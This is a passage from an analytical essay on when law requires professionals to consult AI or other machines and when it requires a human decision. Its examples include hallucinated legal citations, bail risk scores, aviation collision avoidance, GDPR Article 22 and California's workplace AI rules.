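The strongest evidence against a duty to use AI for legal research comes from lawyers who used it badly. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented. It held about 1,600 cases in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal AI. Some of these cases involve people who represented themselves.

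Gardiner Roberts' *Factum containing fake case law likely generated by AI submitted in Ontario* describes the same problem in Ontario, where a lawyer in *Ko v. Li* (2025) filed a written argument with fake cases, probably generated by AI. In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), before the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, the cases were real and correctly cited, but the quotations from them did not exist. The judge thought this might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations". Someone who checked only that the cases existed would have missed the fake quotations.

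A client can lose a case because of how its lawyer uses AI, as happened in a New York trademark dispute. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more invented cases after the court had challenged him. In February 2026 Judge Failla entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's fees and costs. She added that the court did not oppose the use of AI in legal research.

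In 2026, EPIC, an American insurance broker, surveyed senior claims executives at 13 insurers of law firms, and seven had seen more AI-related claims in the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, told Snape that in earlier years insurers worried about AI but saw no claims. The problems she and EPIC describe come from relying on AI too much, and neither reports a claim against a lawyer for failing to use it.

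Misuse looks more dangerous than non-use in these figures partly because misuse is easier to detect. An opponent who looks up an invented case finds nothing, and the lawyer is caught within weeks. If a lawyer working without AI overlooks a real case that would have helped her client, probably nobody will find out. Claims over misuse also began as soon as lawyers started using chatbots, whereas claims over non-use have to wait until competent lawyers regard the tool as normal. The absence of non-use claims is therefore good evidence that there is no general duty to consult AI today, but weak evidence about whether AI research would help clients.

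Judges may come under similar pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expects machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions, at first only with the parties' agreement. He cites a French report that recommends considering algorithms for assessing personal injury compensation. But litigants generally can't sue a judge for a careless decision. They can appeal, and the appeal court will ask whether the decision was wrong or unfair, which does not depend on what software the judge consulted.

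### Auditors

Auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious misstatement. Under the International Standards on Auditing, they can examine every transaction, select particular ones or draw a sample. They must test journal entries for signs that managers have manipulated the accounts, but they can choose how. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors of American listed companies, amended its standards to cover software analysis of electronic data. Auditors who use it must investigate the unusual items it identifies and check that the data are reliable, but they don't have to use it.

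There is a good argument for using the software. Suppose 100 of a company's million payments are fraudulent, and the auditor can examine 60. If she picks them at random, she has a 0.6% chance of seeing at least one fraudulent payment. If software flags 10,000 payments, including 30 of the fraudulent ones, and she picks her 60 from those, her chance rises to about one in six. Although the software checks every payment, she still has to sample, because examining all the flagged ones at ten minutes each would take more than 1,600 hours.

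It is unclear whether audits with AI catch more errors. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed the six largest firms in 2025 and found that they did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. An auditor who worked without the tools could fairly point out that the firms using them had not formally measured the benefit.

The loss would be easier to prove than in medicine because it is a sum of money, and the company's ledgers survive, so an expert can run the software on them years later. In *AssetCo v Grant Thornton*, English courts awarded a company about £22 million because competent audits would have exposed its managers' dishonesty and stopped it from wasting more money on a failing business. A company could argue the same about a fraud that only software would have found, although it must show that it would have acted on the discovery.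 An investor who bought shares in reliance on the accounts has a weaker claim, because auditors normally owe their duty to the company under English law.

### Company directors

Directors have to inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, held a board grossly negligent for approving the sale of the company after a 20-minute oral presentation, without a valuation study. The case could support a duty to consult AI. If a board can have software test the assumptions behind a merger overnight, at trivial cost, not doing so looks like a similar failure to inform itself. In England, directors must meet the standard of care of a reasonably diligent person in their role under the Companies Act 2006, and a higher standard if they have greater knowledge. A director who is an AI expert might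 therefore have to suggest a tool that her colleagues could overlook without being at fault.

Company directors are further from a duty to consult AI. Courts give them wide freedom in business decisions because nobody can say reliably which decision would have turned out best, which also makes it hard to show that AI improves those decisions. A board might breach confidentiality by entering details of an unannounced merger into an outside company's AI system, and directors cannot let a summary replace their own judgment. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court found that directors had breached their duty by approving accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and auditors when their own careful reading would have revealed the mistake. A director who reads only an AI summary of the board papers takes a similar risk.

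Delaware law also gives directors a reason to use AI indirectly. It protects directors who rely in good faith on officers or carefully chosen experts, but the statute refers to persons, and software is not a person, so a cautious board will probably hire a bank and let the bank use AI. Even careless directors face little risk of paying damages, because Delaware has let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness since 1986, and the board usually decides whether the company sues.

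### Armed forces

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders and others who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Many states take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the basic duty to take feasible precautions is widely regarded as binding on every state.

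Some lawyers argue that this can require AI decision support, meaning software that helps identify targets or estimate harm to civilians. A German case gives the argument some weight. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, and it killed dozens of civilians. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the relatives' claims in 2016. It held that German state liability law did not cover military operations abroad, and that the colonel had used the sources of information available to him. If a headquarters has reliable software that detects civilians in aerial video, a commander who doesn't use it has not used all the available sources.

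A commander's duty to consult AI would depend on what is available. Most states deny that the law always requires them to use precision-guided weapons, but a commander who has a suitable one may have to use it when that would spare civilians without giving up much military advantage. The same would presumably apply to AI software, so an army without it would not have to buy it, and a commander under fire would not have to wait for its output.

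Article 57 also limits AI decision support, because a commander who accepts a machine's suggestion without checking it has not done everything feasible to verify the target. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

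Speed can increase harm even if the software is more accurate than people. Suppose analysts working by hand approve 100 targets a month and get 5% wrong, while analysts with AI approve 1,000 and get 2% wrong. Each attack is less likely to hit the wrong target, but the number of wrong targets rises from 5 to 20. Supporters of AI can reply that commanders decide how many attacks to launch, and could use the software to check the original 100 more carefully. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), accepted that AI could help people make decisions that spare civilians, but warned that it could also lead to worse decisions. It recommended preserving human control and judgment, which in practice means giving the people who approve targets enough time to disagree with the software's recommendations.

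## Where does the law require people to consult a machine, and where does it require a human decision?

Some laws require professionals to use a machine, so that duty doesn't have to be established through a negligence claim. In many American states, doctors must look a patient up in a database before prescribing opioids. Airline pilots must obey a collision-avoidance computer even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Other laws require a human decision. From July 2027, for example, Californian employers may not dismiss anyone based on software alone.

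A statute also changes what an injured person has to prove. In many American states, breaking a safety statute is by itself a breach of the duty of care if lawmakers meant the statute to prevent that kind of harm, so a patient doesn't need experts to testify about what competent doctors do. English courts let people sue over a broken statutory duty only if Parliament intended to allow it, though a judge can still treat the failure as evidence of carelessness. In either case, the patient has to prove that the failure caused the harm.

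### A database before a prescription

American states keep databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, so that doctors can see whether a patient already gets them elsewhere. Checking the database was optional at first, and few doctors did it, but many states then made it compulsory. In *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, Buchmueller and Carey (2018) studied patients in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. They found that compulsory checks reduced signs of misuse, such as collecting prescriptions from many doctors, while databases without a mandate had no effect. The reduction was larger where doctors had to check in a broad range of circumstances than where they had to check only when suspicious.

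The database can show a doctor that her patient saw four other doctors last month, which she could not learn from an examination. If she has to check only when she is suspicious, she will miss the patients who have fooled her. But fewer doubtful prescriptions do not guarantee fewer deaths. Some economists have found more heroin deaths after states introduced these mandates, presumably because people who lost their supply of pills switched to heroin.

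In some states the doctor also sees scores calculated by an algorithm. Since June 2018, Michigan has required prescribers to obtain and review a database report before prescribing more than a three-day supply of a controlled drug. The state displays its reports through NarxCare, commercial software that turns a patient's records into scores from 000 to 999, including one for the risk of overdose. The law doesn't specifically require doctors to consult the scores, but a doctor who opens the report will see them.

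In 2021, Maia Szalavitz reported in *WIRED* on a Michigan woman with endometriosis. A hospital stopped giving her opioids, and her gynaecologist's practice dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. She later concluded that drugs prescribed for her sick dogs, which the database listed under her name, had probably raised her scores. A doctor who read the list of prescriptions might have noticed that a vet had written some of them, but the three-digit score would not have shown this. Bamboo Health, which sells NarxCare, says the scores should not be the sole basis for a decision. But a doctor who fears for her licence has a reason to turn away a patient with a high score, and the duty to check does not discourage her from doing so.

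### Software before a scan

In 2014, Congress came closer to requiring doctors to consult AI. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act required doctors who ordered advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, to consult criteria for when a scan is appropriate, using decision-support software that Medicare had approved. The software mostly matched the patient's symptoms to published rules and did not learn from data. A doctor could order the scan against its advice, but Medicare planned to identify doctors who often did so and make them seek approval in advance.

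Medicare never penalised anyone for ignoring the law. A testing period without penalties began in January 2020, according to *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2024), a notice from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. CMS withdrew the rules from January 2024, saying it had exhausted all reasonable options for making the programme work as Congress had written it.

The problem was that a family doctor who ordered a scan had to consult the software, but the radiology practice that performed the scan had to report the consultation on its bill to be paid. The practice could therefore have lost money because of a coding mistake, or because a doctor it didn't employ had not consulted the software. Medicare also had to verify this information as each claim arrived. The agency wanted more time to make sure that it would not wrongly deny claims, according to a summary of the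 new rules by the American College of Radiology (ACR).

Doctors' organisations had also fought the mandate from the start. According to Cardiovascular Business, the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology lobbied Congress against it for almost nine years. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* calls the requirements burdensome, costly and duplicative. These groups had an interest in fewer checks on the scans their members ordered or performed, but an earlier Medicare trial supports part of their complaint. In 2015, Peter Hussey and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the trial's software had found no relevant criteria for nearly two-thirds of orders. Among the orders it could rate, the share rated appropriate rose from about 74% to 81% after doctors began to see its advice. The trial compared two periods without a control group, so some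 of the rise may have come from doctors learning to describe patients in terms the software accepted.

The 2014 statute remains in force, so Medicare could revive the programme, as the law firm Reed Smith pointed out. The agency hasn't said whether or when it will. A modern language model would produce advice on nearly every order, which would remove the gap in coverage. But Medicare would still find it just as hard to withhold a radiologist's fee because another doctor had skipped a step.

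### A score before bail

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions since 2011. The score estimated whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The law favoured releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but a judge could still demand money if she gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The Intercept (2020) summarises a 2018 evaluation by Megan Stevenson, a law professor. In the months after the mandate, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and it rose most for those with low or moderate scores. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson said judges were returning to their earlier habits.

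Stevenson's evaluation, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, covered more than a million criminal cases. It found only a small increase in the number of people released, even though judges required money bail much less often. Presumably many of the people who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. Missed court dates and crimes before trial also rose somewhat. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional differences in trends.

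The Kentucky mandate gave judges less new information than the prescription databases gave doctors. Like the formula in Dane County, the score relied mostly on the charge and the defendant's record, which a judge could already read in the file. Judges also made release decisions many times a week and already had firm habits. Nobody punished a judge for giving a perfunctory reason, but a judge who released someone who then committed a serious crime would see it in the newspapers. Under those conditions, one would expect judges to return gradually to their old habits.

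In other courts, judges who receive a risk score are not always guided by it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reviewed Kentucky's reform alongside one in Virginia and concluded that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the tool. Virginia gives judges a risk score when they sentence people for certain non-violent offences. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's sentencing data with a survey of its judges, found that judges varied widely in how they used the score and disagreed about whether they should use it.

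Judges may also use a score to defend a decision they would have made without it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. In pretrial hearings, judges cited scores selectively to justify harsh conditions, partly because of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites high scores and passes over low ones complies every time with a duty to consider the score, but her decisions become harsher on average.

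Kentucky later began letting pretrial officers release certain low-risk people charged with minor, non-violent offences without asking a judge first. This form of deferral avoids the problem of judges ignoring the score, but only in cases where the state is willing to do without a judge's opinion.

### Commands in the cockpit

Large passenger aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The systems on two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Aviation rules require pilots to follow these commands, which is a stronger duty than having to consult the system.

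The reason is a collision on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The only controller working in that part of the Zurich control centre noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people.

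The crash would probably have been avoided if both crews had obeyed their collision-avoidance computers, with the Tupolev climbing and the Boeing descending, or if both had followed the controller, with the Tupolev descending and the Boeing staying level. German investigators found that the international rules on the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the two crews had grounds for their different choices. The International Civil Aviation Organization then made it explicit that pilots must follow the system's command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path.

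A duty to follow the system's command is reasonable here for several reasons that don't apply to most professional decisions. A pilot has only seconds to act and usually can't check the command at night or in cloud. The system works out the other aircraft's distance by timing its radio replies, which also report its height. Pilots agree on what counts as a good outcome. A pilot who relies on independent judgment can also undermine a plan that depends on two aircraft. By contrast, a radiologist who rejects an AI's flag does not make the software's reading of the next patient's scan more dangerous, and she can usually look again.

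The collision-avoidance system is conventional software that runs fixed calculations, and engineers tested it extensively before regulators gave it this authority, so Überlingen is not good evidence that people should generally obey AI. The accident does show that leaving each person to choose between a machine and a human adviser can be worse than requiring everyone to follow either one.

### What must Chinese judges do?

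In July 2022, the *South China Morning Post* reported that China's judges had to consult AI in every case and write an explanation if they rejected its recommendation. The newspaper drew on an article by the official in charge of information technology at the Supreme People's Court. People discussing AI in courts have often repeated the claim, because it would make China the clearest example of a professional duty to consult AI.

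However, the Supreme People's Court's own policy, set out in a December 2022 opinion, limits AI in the courts to an assisting role, no matter how advanced the technology becomes. AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, its results are for reference only, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. Users may decline help from judicial AI and may stop using it at any time.

The two accounts may describe different things. Since 2020, the court has required judges to search for similar past cases in some situations, such as when there is no clear legal rule or when a case goes to a court's adjudication committee. Judges normally search on a computer, and some courts have software that warns when a sentence is far outside the usual range. An official describing this could easily say that judges have to consult the system. The newspaper report also came five months before the opinion,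 so the court may have changed its position or wanted to correct the impression the report gave.

The opinion is better evidence of the formal rule, because it is the court's own text and the later of the two, but it is weaker evidence of daily practice. A judge whose superiors see an alert whenever she departs from the usual sentence may feel she has to explain herself, even if she has a written right to switch the software off.

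### Europe's tests for a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

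Although the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by computer, data protection authorities have long held that an employee's token approval does not exempt a decision. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

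The court had two main reasons. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. And if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could claim that it hadn't decided anything.

The ruling matters whenever one organisation supplies a score and another makes the final decision. If a hospital buys risk scores from a company and discharges almost every patient with a low score, the company may be making automated decisions about patients, even though a doctor signs each discharge form. It remains unclear how strongly the final decision must depend on the score for the ruling to apply. The share of decisions that match the score can't settle this alone, because a doctor who examines every patient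 carefully will also almost always agree with a very accurate score.

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the strict limits apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they tell people, let them object and offer human intervention. These rules apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on negligence does not cover data protection, so a professional who consults AI to avoid a negligence claim has to check this law separately.

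Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from cameras, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

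These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they will not require a human to make each decision. Article 14 would allow a system to act by default while a trained person watches and can intervene, which is the veto arrangement from the first section. GDPR would then determine whether that person's role was large enough.

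### California and Illinois

American states have written narrower rules for particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Insurers may not let the AI deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that judgment, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still use the software to gather records and flag questions.

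In September 2026 California added a rule that an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). If the employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate the system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, and can ask for a description of his own data that the system used.

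The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The bill is a narrower version of one that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring, pay-related decisions such as promotion, and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected that its notice requirements would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

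The new law has two weak points. It doesn't define "primarily", and litigation will probably test that gap, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. It also lets the reviewer corroborate the system's output with the same data that went into it. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for ten late arrivals, but the clock at his entrance was running fast. A manager who checks the clock records will find ten late arrivals and confirm the recommendation. She would catch the mistake only if she asked the worker or his supervisor, which the law permits but does not require.

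The penalty of $500 per violation is small for a large employer, but the law gains force by shifting the burden of proof. Once somebody shows in an enforcement case that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This will be difficult for an employer without records of its human review.

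California's AB 1979, which takes effect in January 2027, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs care. They also may not let AI perform a clinical function that requires a licence by itself, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, a bill on protecting clinicians who override decision-support software and on who is responsible when they don't override it. The law therefore protects clinicians' professional judgment without the protections that the bill would have given them for disagreeing with an algorithm, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). A hospital might let a nurse override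 an alert but count her overrides against her at her annual review. The medical boards or a court would have to decide whether that violates the duty to take "reasonable steps".

Illinois has gone furthest in limiting how professionals may use AI. Under a law that took effect in August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. They may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve, but not to detect a client's emotions or mental state, even if they make every decision themselves. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

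### Consulting and then deciding

A duty to consult a machine is usually compatible with a duty to have a human decide, because they concern different steps. The Kentucky judge had to look at the score and then make her own decision.

| Rule | Must somebody consult the machine? | Who decides? | What if the person disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription databases | Yes | The prescriber | She may prescribe anyway |
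| Medicare's imaging rule, withdrawn | Yes | The doctor ordering the scan | Medicare planned extra checks on doctors who often disagreed |
| Kentucky's bail law | Yes | The judge | She gives a reason |
| Collision avoidance | Yes | In effect, the system | The pilot must obey unless that is dangerous |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | A human with real influence, with exceptions | The human's view prevails |
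| EU AI Act, from 2027 | No | Either, with a human able to step in | The human can override the system |
| California's insurance law | No | A licensed professional, for refusals of care | The professional's view prevails |
| California's dismissal law, from 2027 | No | The employer, with a human check | The employer may not use the output |
| Illinois's therapy law | No, and it bans some uses | The therapist | The therapist's view prevails |

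Wisconsin's Supreme Court set a similar rule without a statute in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to make it the determining factor, and required the reports judges receive to include written warnings about its limits.

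The rules differ in whether they make it harder to follow the machine or to depart from it. Kentucky judges had to write an explanation only when they departed from the score. California's dismissal law requires an employer to find evidence before acting on the software's recommendation, but not before ignoring it. Kentucky's approach makes sense where the machine is usually right and people tend to resist it. California's seems better for dismissals, where a wrong answer means someone loses their job and managers have every reason to save time. Requiring reasons either way would be the most even-handed rule, but also the one people would be most tempted to satisfy with a stock phrase.

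Real conflicts arise in a few situations. A therapist in Illinois can't be negligent for failing to use software that reads her clients' emotions, however accurate it becomes, because using it would be illegal. The rule for pilots conflicts with any general principle that a human must make the final decision. EU data protection law allows such exceptions, but a legislature would have to make them openly, in a statute that authorises the automated decision and includes safeguards.

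The most common conflict occurs when the person the law requires to make a decision only signs it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a computer had matched diagnoses to treatments. Cigna said that the process sped up payment for routine treatments and didn't deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours of a doctor's time. At five minutes each, they take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. A law that requires a doctor's decision but doesn't address how many cases she handles leaves an insurer with a strong financial reason to choose the 1.2-second reviews.

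Advisory software can in effect make a decision even when nobody orders staff to follow it. Insurers used Colossus, a program from the 1990s, to value injury claims. They called it advisory, and their staff could depart from its figures. But according to *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (*Colorado Lawyer*, 2026), by the trial lawyer Rick Wagner, litigation and regulators' investigations revealed that it often put heavy pressure on settlements. Wagner distinguishes assistance, where a person evaluates the output and can override it, from substitution, where the output in effect determines the result. Substitution can come from workload, performance targets, or a rule that staff must document every departure. In his view, an organisation that arranges its work this way remains responsible for the harm that predictably follows.

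It is hard to prove from the outside that a reviewer approves recommendations without assessing them. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals, 30 of them mistaken. A careful reviewer who stops 20 of the mistaken ones and approves the rest has overridden 2% of the recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 20 at random has the same override rate but will, on average, stop 0.6 of the mistakes. To tell them apart, a regulator would need records of what each reviewer looked at and how long each review took. Another method is to mix in some recommendations the employer knows to be wrong and count how many each reviewer stops.

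### Has anyone made consulting AI itself compulsory?

The mandates described above require people to consult databases, published criteria, points-based scores and fixed calculations, rather than modern AI. California's recent debate was about limiting AI. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed three of the five health-related AI bills that reached him in September 2026 and vetoed two. The signed bills preserve clinicians' judgment, require developers and users of decision-support systems to reduce and document bias, and require human review of automated employment decisions. Newsom praised the aims of the other two and urged legislators to return to them. As the firm describes them, none of the five would have required a clinician to consult AI.

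A Medicare pilot called WISeR, designed to run in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031, comes closer to a mandate. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments it considers prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. Doctors must either request approval beforehand or have their claims reviewed after treatment, but they don't have to consult the AI themselves. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

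As in the Cigna process, the reviewing companies in the pilot gain from refusals. Medicare pays them partly out of the spending they prevent. Whether the clinicians' review amounts to more than a signature will depend on how many cases each clinician has to handle and whether Medicare checks the refusals.
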